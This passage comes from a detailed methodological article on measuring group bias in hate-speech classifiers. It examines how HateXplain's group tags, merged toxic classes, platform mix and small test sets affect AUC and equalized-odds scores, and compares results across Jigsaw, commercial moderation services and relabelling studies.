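A classifier that has only learned to recognise Gab can appear biased against particular groups, even if it ignores which group a post mentions. Suppose it gives every Gab post the same high score and every tweet the same low score. About 73% of the toxic posts in HateXplain come from Gab. If 80% of the normal posts about one group also came from Gab, that group's BPSN AUC would be about 0.47, worse than chance. If only 10% of another group's normal posts came from Gab, its BPSN AUC would be about 0.82. The disparity is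 real, because harmless posts about the first group would get high scores more often, but adding harmless sentences with the group's name to the training data, as Dixon and colleagues did, might not fix it.

Researchers can look for this effect because each post's identifier ends in "gab" or "twitter". They could compute the bias metrics separately for each site, but this would leave even fewer posts per group. *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (2023) treats the Gab and Twitter posts as separate datasets to test whether a classifier trained on one platform works on another.

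### Sixteen groups reduced to ten

Workers chose the groups for each post from a list and could select several. In their slides, Mathew and colleagues list sixteen groups under five headings:

| Heading | Kept for the bias tests | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Race | African, Arab, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic | |
| Religion | Islam, Jewish | Buddhism, Christian, Hindu |
| Gender | Women | Men |
| Sexual orientation | LGBTQ | Heterosexual |
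| Miscellaneous | Refugee | Indigenous |

Mathew and colleagues gave a post a group tag when at least two of its three annotators chose it, then kept only groups with at least 100 posts, which left ten. Posts about the other six groups stayed in the dataset and are part of the background for every group in the bias tests. Hindus are one of the six, so a classifier that flagged every mention of them would get no subgroup score showing this.

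The published list also omits some tags that exist in the data. In Hugging Face's copy, two workers tagged a hateful Gab post "Disability", among other groups. Its absence from the ten is notable because an insult for people with intellectual disabilities is one of the three words that workers highlighted most often in offensive posts. Writers often aim the word at somebody else, so its frequency doesn't prove that many posts discuss disabled people. But the standard HateXplain bias test can't measure whether classifiers treat posts about disabled people fairly.

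One of the ten groups appears as "Homosexual" in the data files but as "LGBTQ" in the paper by Mathew and colleagues. A score for "LGBTQ" posts seems to cover bisexual and transgender people, but the stored tag refers only to homosexuality. Workers may have used that tag for attacks on transgender people when nothing closer was on the list, or they may have chosen "Other". The score is best read as a result for posts that two workers associated with gay people.

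### What a tag on a harmless post means

Mathew and colleagues describe the group tags in two ways. In the abstract, they define the target community as the victim of the hateful or offensive speech in a post. In the introduction, they write that annotators selected the communities "mentioned in the post", and they also define the bias metrics in terms of posts that mention a community. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for hatexplain* contains both versions, with "victim" in the summary and "present in the post" in the data field descriptions.

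The two descriptions usually lead to the same tag for an attack on a group, but not for a harmless post. A normal post has no victim, so a worker who took the first description literally would select "None" for every normal post. If workers did this, the subgroup AUC and the BPSN AUC would be impossible to compute, because both bias metrics need normal posts with a group tag.

Four records from the public data show what workers did in practice:

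| Post | Three class labels | Three sets of tags | Combined record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet calling safe workplaces a must for all women | Normal, normal, normal | Women; Women; Women | Normal: Women |
| Gab post praising legal Mexican immigrants and accepting the deportation of others | Offensive, normal, normal | Hispanic; Hispanic, Refugee; Hispanic, Refugee | Normal: Hispanic, Refugee |
| Gab post claiming that feminism has robbed women of their dignity | Normal, offensive, normal | None; Women; Women | Normal: Women |
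| Gab post that all three workers found offensive | Offensive, offensive, offensive | Hispanic, Islam, Refugee; Arab, Hispanic, Islam, Men, Women, Refugee; Hispanic, Islam, Refugee | Offensive: Hispanic, Islam, Refugee |

All three workers tagged the workplace tweet "Women" even though nobody is its victim, so they were tagging a mention. The feminism post shows that workers didn't always agree on the task. One chose "normal" and "None" although the post contains the word "women", and may have thought that a harmless post has no target. Another found the post offensive and tagged women as its target. Only the third worker's label and tag both match the combined record.

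A tag on a normal post therefore means that at least two workers thought the group worth recording, for whatever reason. Researchers have taken it to mean more than that. *Why Is It Hate Speech?* (Kim, Lee and Sohn, 2022) describes the BPSN AUC as a test on non-toxic sentences "whose target is the specific subgroup". Baldini and colleagues treat the same tags as mentions, and so does *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), which still reports the three GMB scores from the original paper.

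The BPSN AUC depends heavily on how workers used the group tag, because it compares normal posts about a group with toxic posts about anything else. If workers sometimes reserved the tag for posts that seemed hostile, the tagged normal posts would include too many borderline cases like the one about feminism. Many friendly or neutral mentions would go untagged and be counted as background posts.

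Suppose ten normal posts mention women. Six are friendly, and a classifier scores them at 0.2. The other four are borderline and score 0.6. Half of the toxic background posts score 0.5 and the other half 0.9. Every toxic post scores higher than the friendly posts, and half of them score higher than the borderline ones, so the BPSN AUC is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.80. If workers tag all four borderline posts but only two of the friendly ones as mentioning women, the AUC becomes (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.67. The classifier would seem more biased against women only because workers left friendly posts untagged.

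Researchers could investigate this without new annotators by searching the normal posts for words such as "women" or "Muslims" and counting how many have no matching tag. Dataset creators could also ask annotators a clearer question from the start. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, annotators mark the groups in a post whether or not it is hateful, so even supportive posts have tags, as *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) points out.

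The two-of-three rule also puts some toxic posts in the wrong set for a bias test. All three workers called one Gab post in the public data hateful, but they tagged it with four, three and eight groups. Muslims, gay people, Hispanic people and refugees had at least two votes each and kept their tags. Women, Jews, Arabs, Asians and Black people had one vote each and lost theirs. In the bias test for Asian people, this post would count as background, even though one worker thought it concerned them. It would also count in the tests for all four groups that kept their tags, so the ten group scores are not independent. The offensive post in the last row of the table would likewise count in three tests.

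### Merging hateful and offensive posts

The bias tests merge the hateful and offensive classes into one toxic class because the metrics of Borkan and colleagues require exactly two kinds of post. Merging also helps because workers who agree that a post is unacceptable often disagree about whether it is hateful or merely offensive, and this disagreement doesn't matter when both count as toxic.

It also combines posts that have little in common. According to *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023), offensive posts in HateXplain use offensive terms without directing them at any particular person or group. The same paper describes all hateful and offensive posts as annotated with the community they target. The two statements can't both be literally true, since a post directed at nobody has no target. A tag on an offensive post may record a group that the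 writer mentioned or one that people associate with an offensive word.

Kim and colleagues print an example from the dataset in which the writer complains that friends are being openly racist towards Asians, and uses a coarse word for a woman. Its class label is "offensive". If two workers tagged it "Asian", the bias tests would count it as a toxic post about Asian people, in the same class as calls to attack them. A classifier that gave the post a low toxicity score because the writer objects to racism would get a lower Asian subgroup AUC.

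The mix of hateful and offensive posts also differs by group. On Gab, 62% of toxic posts are hateful, while on Twitter, 77% are offensive. Attacks on Jews and Muslims are prominent among the hateful posts, and insults to women among the offensive ones, so the subgroup AUC measures performance on a different task for each group. For Jews, it mostly measures whether a classifier can separate hatred from harmless mentions. For women, it depends more on whether the classifier can separate coarse language from harmless mentions, which may well be harder because people also use coarse words among friends. A classifier could therefore score lower for women even if it handles comparable posts about each group equally well.

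Finally, merging the classes hides whether a classifier rates attacks on one group as less severe than attacks on another. Suppose a site deletes hateful posts but only hides offensive ones behind a warning. If its classifier called attacks on women "offensive" and identical attacks on Muslims "hateful", more of the attacks on women would remain online. Both labels count as toxic on the merged test, so the classifier could still get a perfect score. Davidson and colleagues saw this tendency in their coders. In HateXplain, women are again the leading target in the offensive class but not among the top three in the hateful class. That pattern could reflect how people on the two sites write about women, how the workers judged those posts, or both.

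### How many test posts each group has

Mathew and colleagues computed all their bias scores on the test set, a tenth of the data. Hugging Face lists 15,383 posts for training, 1,922 for development and 1,924 for testing, totaling the 19,229 posts with a majority label. The split preserves the class proportions, so the test set should have about 1,142 toxic posts and 782 normal ones. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), which used only hateful and offensive posts from HateXplain, reports exactly 1,142.

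Mathew and colleagues don't state how many of these posts concern each group. Readers can compute the exact numbers from the public files, which include every worker's labels and tags and the identifiers of the test posts. Published figures exist only for broader categories. Baldini and colleagues count 685 test posts with a race tag, 468 with a religion tag and 375 with a gender tag, without separating toxic posts from normal ones.

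These figures set an upper limit for each group within a category. The five race groups share 685 posts, and Black people, who rank among the top targets in both toxic classes, probably account for a large part of them. A group that barely met the 100-post minimum would have about ten test posts. *MAFIA* (2024) reports that the nine groups in the Kaggle contest each have between 511 and 5,155 comments in Jigsaw's test set. Even the smallest of these groups, psychiatric or mental illness, has more test posts than all the religions in HateXplain combined.

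How much this matters can be estimated with a standard formula for the sampling error of an AUC. For an AUC of A, measured on n⁺ toxic and n⁻ normal posts, the squared standard error is approximately

[A(1 − A) + (n⁺ − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n⁻ − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (n⁺n⁻)

The next table applies the approximation to a measured subgroup AUC of 0.70. The group sizes are hypothetical, and 60% of each group's posts are toxic, about the same share as in the whole dataset. The last column gives the range within 1.96 standard errors of 0.70, which should include the true value about 95% of the time. The approximation is crude for the smallest groups.

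| Posts with the tag in the dataset | Toxic test posts | Normal test posts | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 4 | 0.36 to 1.00 |
| 200 | 12 | 8 | 0.47 to 0.93 |
| 500 | 30 | 20 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 4,000 | 240 | 160 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

With four normal posts, each appears in a quarter of the pairs, so a change in one of their scores can move the AUC by up to 0.25. A shortage of normal posts is a problem in larger groups too. If 45 of 50 test posts were toxic, the range would be 0.49 to 0.91 instead of 0.56 to 0.84.

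The same noise affects the GMB scores because they give extra weight to the lowest AUC. In the earlier example with nine groups at 0.85, a tenth group at 0.60 lowered the GMB score to 0.79. If that group's true AUC were 0.80 and chance variation in a few posts had produced the 0.60, the GMB score should have been 0.84. A small group can therefore lower the GMB score even when the model treats it no worse than before.

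### The results for Asian and Hispanic people

Mathew and colleagues drew attention to two groups in comparing their classifiers. One was Asian people, for whom the subgroup AUC was about 0.7 even with the best model, a version of BERT that also learned from the highlighted words. That model's GMB score for subgroup AUC was 0.807. If the Asian score was exactly 0.70 and the other nine groups all had the same score, that score would have been about 0.83.

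A difference of 0.13 would be serious if it were reliable. In the table, the range for 500 posts reaches 0.84, so the difference could be due to chance if the dataset had that many posts about Asian people. With 1,000 posts, chance would be a less likely explanation. There is also a selection effect, because the lowest of ten noisy scores will usually be lower than that group's true value. The result is a good reason to collect more posts about Asian people, but weak evidence that classifiers perform worse on those posts than on posts about any other group.

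Most of the classifiers tended to score normal posts about Hispanic people too high, though the version of BERT trained on highlighted words did much better. Mathew and colleagues present the scores only in a chart, without ranges for sampling error. A few posts like the one about Mexican immigrants could affect these results. That post praises one group of immigrants and accepts the deportation of another, and one worker in three found it offensive. A high score would match that worker's judgment but count against the classifier in the BPSN AUC. If many of the normal Hispanic posts are arguments about immigration on Gab, the high scores may be due to the platform or the topic rather than the group.

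In 2022, Kim and colleagues tested their own classifiers on the same ten groups and found much smaller differences between the groups' scores. This suggests that the posts and their labels do not make low scores for particular groups inevitable. However, the study used the same test set, so it does not independently test whether the original differences would appear with new posts.

A better check is to test every group with the same sentences. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, did this with 421 templates from HateCheck, a published set of test sentences for hate-speech classifiers. Each template appears in seven versions that differ only in the group mentioned: women, transgender people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. All four large language models they tested had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and on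 harmless sentences) above 0.95 on the full HateCheck set.

Differences between groups in false positives largely disappeared when the sentences were identical. In the full set, these differences had come mostly from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves and which HateCheck includes only for some groups. Differences in false negatives remained. Two of the models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

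HateCheck has no Asian or Hispanic versions, and these models are far newer than BERT, so the experiment can't settle what happened in HateXplain. It does make the result for Hispanic people harder to interpret, because each group in HateXplain has its own set of normal posts and some sets may be harder than others. Conversely, a real bias could be mistaken for a difference between the posts. Two of the models missed more attacks on women than on other groups in otherwise identical sentences, and HateXplain's merged toxic class would make such a bias hard to separate from the different kinds of abuse each group receives.

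## The same classifiers tested on Jigsaw and HateXplain

A bias score from Jigsaw's comments is hard to compare with one from HateXplain when different researchers trained different models on each. Baldini and colleagues partly solved this problem by fine-tuning the same 14 language models on both datasets and measuring bias the same way each time. Fine-tuning here means taking a published model already trained on large amounts of general text and continuing its training on labelled posts. The smallest model, ALBERT, has 12 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest, DeBERTa-large, has 400 million. All of the models date from 2021 or earlier and are very small by present standards.

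Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned one version of each model on Jigsaw and another on HateXplain, so a difference in results can come from the training posts, the test posts or both. They used broad groups (any mention of religion, of race or of gender), partly because most narrower groups make up less than 1% of the data. For each group, they computed the equalized odds gap between its posts and all the others.

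### Fourteen models and eleven seeds

| | Jigsaw | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Training posts | 1,443,899 | 15,383 |
| Test posts | 97,320 | 1,924 |
| Toxic share | About 8% | About 59% |
| Test posts tagged for religion | 3,316 (3.4%) | 468 (24%) |
| Test posts tagged for race | 1,911 (2.0%) | 685 (36%) |
| Test posts tagged for gender | 4,367 (4.5%) | 375 (19%) |
| Spread of the gap between models | 0.10 | 0.15 |
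| Spread between seeds of one model | Up to 0.05 | 0.15 or more for several models |
| Correlation of gap with model size | −0.36 | −0.19 |

The models differed more in their gaps than in their balanced accuracy. On Jigsaw, all of them were about 95% accurate, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have had almost nothing to go on. (Calling every comment normal would already be about 92% accurate.)

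Baldini and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning with 11 random seeds, numbers that determine the order of the training posts and the starting values of the model's last layers. On HateXplain, the religion gap of DeBERTa-large ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 depending on the seed, which put the model among the best or the worst in the study. Its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80.

Balanced accuracy can stay the same because errors can move between groups. Suppose 80 of HateXplain's 782 normal test posts concern religion. If a second run misclassifies 15 more of those 80 and 15 fewer of the other 702, the overall false positive rate is unchanged. But the rate for religion rises by 0.19 and the rate for the rest falls by 0.02, so the difference between the two rates changes by 0.21.

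If the results are roughly normally distributed, a range of 0.19 over 11 runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.06, and two runs of the same model would differ by about 0.07 on average. A difference of that size between two models, each trained once, is therefore not good evidence that one is fairer.

Larger models had slightly smaller gaps, but size accounts for only about 13% of the variation on Jigsaw and 4% on HateXplain. DistilBERT, one of the small models, had the best combination of balanced accuracy and religion gap on HateXplain. Baldini and colleagues report p-values of 0.000005 and 0.017 for the correlations between size and gap. These are close to what about 154 independent runs would give, but the 11 runs of each model are not independent tests of the effect of size. The models also differ in design and in the text they were pretrained on, as Baldini and colleagues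 acknowledge, so the study can't isolate the effect of size.

The amount of training data mattered more, at least on Jigsaw. When Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned on growing portions of the dataset, the religion gap generally kept shrinking after accuracy had levelled off. A team that stops collecting data once accuracy stops rising may therefore stop too early. On HateXplain, accuracy was still rising at the full dataset size, and the gap fluctuated without a clear trend. Baldini and colleagues suggest that training is less stable on such a small dataset.

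### How large a gap chance can produce

The small test set adds to the instability. A false positive rate p measured on n normal posts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If a classifier wrongly marks 30% of 80 normal posts about religion, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 80), or about 0.05. The true rate could easily be from 0.20 to 0.40.

Chance also makes a fair classifier look biased. The equalized odds gap is the larger of two absolute differences, so it can't be negative, and random errors can't cancel out to give an average of zero. If there is no true difference in either rate, and the two measured differences are independent with standard errors s₁ and s₂, the average gap is approximately

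√(2/π) × √(s₁² + s₂²)

A classifier with a true positive rate of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.30 for every group would still show an average gap of about 0.05 by chance on HateXplain, if the test posts about religion included 388 toxic and 80 normal ones. On Jigsaw, the average gap would be about 0.02 if the rates were 0.60 and 0.03 for every group and 500 of the 3,316 religion comments were toxic. The splits into toxic and normal are assumptions, but the comparison shows that the average gap to expect from a classifier with equal rates across groups differs between the two datasets.

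Most of the uncertainty comes from whichever class is scarce. In these examples, that is normal posts for HateXplain and toxic comments for Jigsaw.

Seed variation is a separate problem, since all 11 runs use the same test posts. But each changed decision has a larger effect on the false positive rate when the test set is small. Eight changed decisions move the rate by 0.10 with 80 normal posts, but would move it by 0.003 with 2,800.

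### Two gaps on different scales

Even with unlimited test posts, a difference of 0.15 on HateXplain would not mean the same as 0.15 on Jigsaw, partly because the posts without a religion tag differ. On Jigsaw, most of them are ordinary remarks on the news. On HateXplain, they include attacks on Black people, women and refugees, and even the normal posts contain words from a hate-speech list. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 30% of normal posts about religion in both datasets, but 2% of other normal posts on Jigsaw and 25% on HateXplain. The differences are then 0.28 and 0.05, so the classifier looks much fairer on HateXplain even though it wrongly flags harmless posts about religion just as often.

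The share of toxic posts doesn't appear in the formula for equalized odds, which compares posts with the same label, but it influences what the classifier learns. If a phrase is five times as common in toxic posts as in normal ones, a post containing it has a 30% chance of being toxic when 8% of all posts are toxic, as in Jigsaw (odds of 0.08/0.92 × 5 = 0.43). The chance is 88% when 59% are toxic, as in HateXplain. At a threshold of 0.5, a well-calibrated classifier would pass the post on Jigsaw and mark it as toxic on HateXplain.

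A Jigsaw classifier at this threshold therefore tends to miss toxic comments and rarely flags normal ones. Groups have little room to differ in false positives, so the equalized odds gap will often come from the true positive rate. A HateXplain classifier makes many more false positives, so its gap is more likely to come from them. The gap may then measure attacks left online for Jigsaw but harmless posts removed for HateXplain.

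The groups also differ between the datasets. Jigsaw's religion tag marks any mention of religion, while the same tag on a toxic HateXplain post usually marks the target of the post. Baldini and colleagues' gender group includes sexual orientation on Jigsaw but only men and women on HateXplain.

It is hard to say which of these differences matters most, because the datasets differ in both source and sampling. Garg and colleagues describe experiments by Razo and Kübler, who varied the sampling method on the same data and concluded that the source of the text affected a toxic dataset more than the sampling method did. If that holds here, selecting Jigsaw comments with HateXplain's word list would not make the two test sets equivalent.

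### Comments that nobody tagged

Jigsaw never sent most comments for identity tagging, so some comments counted as "not about religion" do mention it. Baldini and colleagues argue in an appendix that this doesn't distort equalized odds. They write the gap as the difference between the rate on tagged comments and the rate on all comments with the same class label. Neither rate requires knowing which untagged comments mention religion.

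In the main text, however, they compare each group with its complement, which does depend on the tags. Let T be the classifier's rate on posts about religion and B its rate on posts about anything else. If a share c of the complement is about religion but has no tag, the measured difference is

T − [(1 − c)B + cT] = (1 − c)(T − B)

With c at 10%, a true difference of 0.20 becomes 0.18. This error is small and always makes the classifier look fairer. Comparing with all posts instead, as in the appendix formula, would remove the dependence on missing tags but shrink the difference by the group's share of the posts. If a quarter of the posts with a given label concern religion, as is plausible for HateXplain, 0.20 becomes 0.15. The reduction would be much smaller on Jigsaw, where far fewer comments concern religion, so the formula would make the two datasets even harder to compare.

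Both versions also need the tagged comments to be typical of all comments about the group. More precisely, among comments about religion with the same class label, the chance of being tagged must not depend on how the classifier would judge them. This is doubtful for Jigsaw, because Borkan and colleagues used models to preselect some of the comments for tagging. Suppose 60% of normal comments about religion use obvious words such as "Muslim", and a classifier wrongly marks 12% of these but only 4% of the rest. Its actual false positive rate for religion is 8.8%. If preselection raises the share of comments with obvious words to 90% among the tagged comments, the measured rate is 11.2%. If the rate for other comments is 3%, the difference grows from 0.058 to 0.082. Tagging more comments in the same way would not correct this.

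Researchers can avoid the first error by leaving out comments that no identity rater saw. Avoiding the second would require a random sample of comments with identity tags.

### Closing the gap after training

Baldini and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by changing only the models' outputs. One method, from Hardt and colleagues, randomly reverses some of a classifier's decisions. It sets the probability of reversal for each combination of group and decision so that the groups have equal error rates and the classifier makes as few errors as possible.

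The refugee example from the first section shows how this can increase errors. The classifier had true and false positive rates of 0.90 and 0.30 on posts about refugees, and 0.80 and 0.10 on the others. The best solution changes about 7% of the classifier's toxic labels on refugee posts to harmless, and 20% of its harmless labels on the other posts to toxic. Both groups then have rates of 0.84 and 0.28, so the gap is 0. But the expected number of errors among the 400 posts rises from 62 to about 95. On average, only about one more harmless refugee post is labeled correctly, while 36 more harmless posts about other subjects are labeled toxic.

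The second method, Fair Score Transformer, adjusts the scores before applying a threshold. Its user can choose how large a difference between groups to allow, and so trade some fairness for accuracy. Baldini and colleagues applied it to BERT on Jigsaw at the level of the broad groups, then measured the gap for narrower ones as well:

| Group | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Any religion | 0.18 | 0.08 |
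| Muslim | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Christian | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Jewish | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Any race | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Black | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| White | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Any gender or sexual orientation | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Female | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Male | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| LGBT | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The method cut the religion gap by more than half and lowered accuracy by about 2%. It also halved the gap for the broad gender group, but did not reduce the gap for LGBT comments. Baldini and colleagues take the similar results for men and women as support for using broad groups. The religion results are an argument against doing so, since the gap for Muslims was more than three times the gap for Jews.

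Both methods did less well on HateXplain. The random reversals still reduced the religion gap substantially, but in some cases balanced accuracy fell by more than six percentage points. Fair Score Transformer had a smaller effect, and some improvements on the development posts disappeared on the test posts, although the reduction for BERT lasted or even grew. Changing the threshold alone sometimes helped on Jigsaw but not on HateXplain. With only 481 development posts about religion, a method can easily adapt to chance differences that don't recur in the test set.

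A site that used the random reversals would also need to know which group each new post concerns. It would have to tag posts with a second classifier, whose mistakes would carry over into the correction.

### Five moderation services on both datasets

Commercial services offer a cleaner comparison because researchers can send posts from both datasets to the same classifier. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues did this in 2024 with five services and four datasets, including Civil Comments and HateXplain (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025).

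| Service | False positives, Civil Comments | False positives, HateXplain | False negatives, Civil Comments | False negatives, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 20.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 61.2% | 28.1% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 42.3% | 20.9% | 20.6% |

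Every service had more false positives on HateXplain than on Civil Comments. Perspective's rate was almost 13 times as high, a difference of 39 percentage points between two sets of supposedly harmless text. That is larger than DeBERTa-large's worst religion gap. Part of the difference arises because Hartmann and colleagues kept only the Civil Comments texts on which all raters agreed, which removed many of the hard cases. HateXplain, whose normal posts are harder, required only two votes out of three. The Civil Comments texts are also longer, at 48 words on average, and Hartmann and colleagues suggest that this made them easier to classify.

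Hartmann and colleagues describe all their datasets as half toxic, but their accuracies and error rates for HateXplain are consistent with each other only if about 59% of the posts were toxic, the same share as in the original dataset. The share of toxic posts affects accuracy but not the error rates in the table, since each rate is calculated from only toxic or only non-toxic posts.

They also compared groups, using the pinned AUC that Borkan and colleagues had abandoned. It is an AUC on a sample in which half the posts concern the group and half come from the whole dataset. These are the results for the three services that did best overall and the six groups available in both datasets:

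| Group | Amazon: Civil Comments | Amazon: HateXplain | OpenAI: Civil Comments | OpenAI: HateXplain | Perspective: Civil Comments | Perspective: HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Black | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Female | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Jewish | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
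| Muslim | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Which groups the classifiers handle best and worst depends on the dataset. All three services did worst on LGBTQIA+ comments in Civil Comments, but Amazon and OpenAI did best on this group in HateXplain. Asian people had the lowest score with all three services on HateXplain, but one of the three highest on Civil Comments. Mathew and colleagues had also found a low score for Asian people with their BERT models. Since Amazon and Perspective separate toxic from normal comments about Asian people well elsewhere, the cause is more likely to be HateXplain's posts about Asian people, or the labels on those posts, than a general weakness of classifiers. Google's and Microsoft's services, which did worse overall, had no such difficulty with these posts.

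Hartmann and colleagues also replaced words for marginalized groups with words for dominant groups and compared each sentence's scores before and after the swap. This way, they didn't have to rely on correct labels or assume that the posts for each group were equally difficult. They used 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores the most in both sets and with every service.

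OpenAI's service could still have its highest AUC on HateXplain's LGBTQIA+ posts, because an AUC can stay high when all of a group's scores rise together. The swap test detects such a rise directly.

### Comparing marginalized groups with dominant ones

A comparison with all other posts can't show whether a classifier treats Muslims worse than Christians. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, wanted to compare such groups directly and used only Jigsaw's data because they knew of no other toxicity dataset that covered both marginalized and non-marginalized groups. They named HateXplain among those that did not.

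The objection doesn't hold for race, because White people are one of HateXplain's ten groups and researchers could compare posts about them with posts about Black or Asian people. It does hold in practice for religion and gender. Annotators could tag Christians and men, but neither group had the 100 posts needed for the bias tests.

Elsafoury and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw comments that human raters had tagged for identity. They measured how much the true positive rate, false positive rate and AUC differed between marginalized and dominant groups. On the original test comments, the true positive rate differed more than the false positive rate in all nine combinations of model and attribute. This supports the expectation that gaps on Jigsaw come mainly from missed toxic comments.

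They then built a second test set of 55,476 comments by swapping identities, so that each comment about one religion, for example, also appeared in versions about the others. The models were the same in both tests, but the differences in true positive rate changed considerably:

| Attribute | ALBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.081 → 0.038 | 0.111 → 0.036 | 0.084 → 0.031 |
| Race | 0.044 → 0.002 | 0.017 → 0.002 | 0.127 → 0.011 |
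| Religion | 0.060 → 0.108 | 0.027 → 0.062 | 0.030 → 0.160 |

Elsafoury and colleagues conclude that fairness scores improve on balanced data. Across all three measures, 19 of 27 differences shrank and eight grew. One of the eight was RoBERTa's difference for religion, which was only 0.03 on the original comments but more than five times as large on matched comments. The original comments about each religion apparently differed in a way that offset the model's bias. An uneven test set can therefore make a biased classifier look fair, or a fair one look biased.

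The swapped comments keep their original labels, which is a weakness because raters might have judged a comment about Christians differently if it had been about Muslims. A classifier that matched those judgments would then score lower for treating the two versions differently.

Training on swapped comments reduced the differences further in most cases. RoBERTa's difference in true positive rate for religion fell from 0.160 to 0.003, while its AUC rose from 0.851 to 0.873. But for race, the difference grew from 0.011 to 0.038. The test was favourable because the training and test comments had been swapped in a similar way, and it doesn't show how the models would treat comments that refer to a group indirectly.

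### Larger models and more even test sets

Recent studies of large language models have the same difficulty separating a model's bias from the content of its test. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports results for Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, on 7,838 texts from the HateBench-Set benchmark. F1 scores ranged from 78.3% for texts about sexuality to 89.6% for texts about religion. The paper warns that good results on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

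F1 combines recall, which is the true positive rate, with precision, the share of texts marked toxic that really are. Precision depends on how many of the texts are toxic. A classifier with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.84 if half the texts are toxic, but only 0.76 if a quarter are. F1 can thus differ by eight points between two groups even when the classifier makes errors at the same rates for both. The toxic share can't fully explain the difference here, because recall also differed, at 73.0% for sexuality and 85.1% for religion.

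The definition of hate speech can also change a disparity. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition to their prompts, one model, Hy4 Preview, missed more hateful sentences about immigrants. The gap between its false negative rate for these sentences and its rate for the same sentences about other groups grew from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points. The definition mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration, and the model's output cited this omission as the reason. The gap for women fell only slightly, from 8.3 to 6.7 points, although the definition explicitly covers sex. Jigsaw's and HateXplain's annotators were given different definitions, which may explain some of the differences between the two datasets' results for the same group.

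Giving each group the same number of test posts can make groups more comparable. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) describes a test of language models with 666 hateful and 666 non-hateful texts for each of ten target groups. With 666 texts, an error rate of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.018, compared with 0.05 for 80 texts. The equal split between hateful and non-hateful texts also keeps precision from varying with the toxic share. To fill the smaller groups, the researchers had to add texts that originally targeted several groups and relabel them as targeting one, so the texts for some groups are more mixed than for others.

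## Labelling the same posts again

Giving every group the same number of test posts doesn't correct wrong labels. The most direct way to check labels is to have new annotators judge the same posts, but the result depends on which posts they see and which question they are asked.

### Three readings of one post

In 2021 Arhin and colleagues relabelled 100 random posts each from HateXplain, Jigsaw's Civil Comments data and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). SBIC contains 45,318 posts, and its annotators also recorded targets and implied prejudices. All five authors labelled the posts from the first two datasets, and three of them labelled the SBIC posts. They judged every post under three readings and took a majority vote for each reading. The table shows how often their labels matched the original ones, counting hateful posts as offensive.

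| Reading | A post is offensive if | HateXplain | Jigsaw | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | it contains a word the annotator finds offensive | 77% | 91% | 54% |
| Relaxed | its message is offensive, whoever wrote it | 80% | 92% | 86% |
| In-group | it would be offensive even from a member of the group | 78% | 92% | 84% |

The Jigsaw figures are not very informative, because 91 of the 100 comments were normal and calling every comment normal would also have matched 91% of the labels. On SBIC, the strict reading did barely better than the 48% expected by chance. Many offensive posts there are jokes that contain no offensive words. The three HateXplain figures are too close to rank, since each has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

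About a fifth of the HateXplain labels changed under every reading, but this doesn't mean a fifth were wrong. When the authors labelled the SBIC posts a second time, at least a week later, they matched their own earlier labels only 86% to 91% of the time on average.

Arhin and colleagues also compared the labels with the output of Perspective API and Detoxify. On HateXplain, these classifiers matched about 75% of the strict labels but only about 61% of the original ones. Arhin and colleagues treat this agreement as a rough sign of label quality, but it may only show that the classifiers, like the strict reading, rely heavily on offensive words.

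The paper makes two errors in describing HateXplain. Its count of 12,334 offensive posts includes the 919 undecided ones. It also describes the sample as 61 offensive and 39 normal posts in one table, but as 39 offensive and 61 normal in another. The first split fits the full dataset. The second table must have swapped the new labels too. It lists only 32 posts as offensive under the strict reading, and if 61 were offensive originally, at least 29 labels would differ and agreement could not reach 77%. With the rows corrected, 68 posts are offensive under the strict reading and 61 under the relaxed one.

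### Who is speaking?

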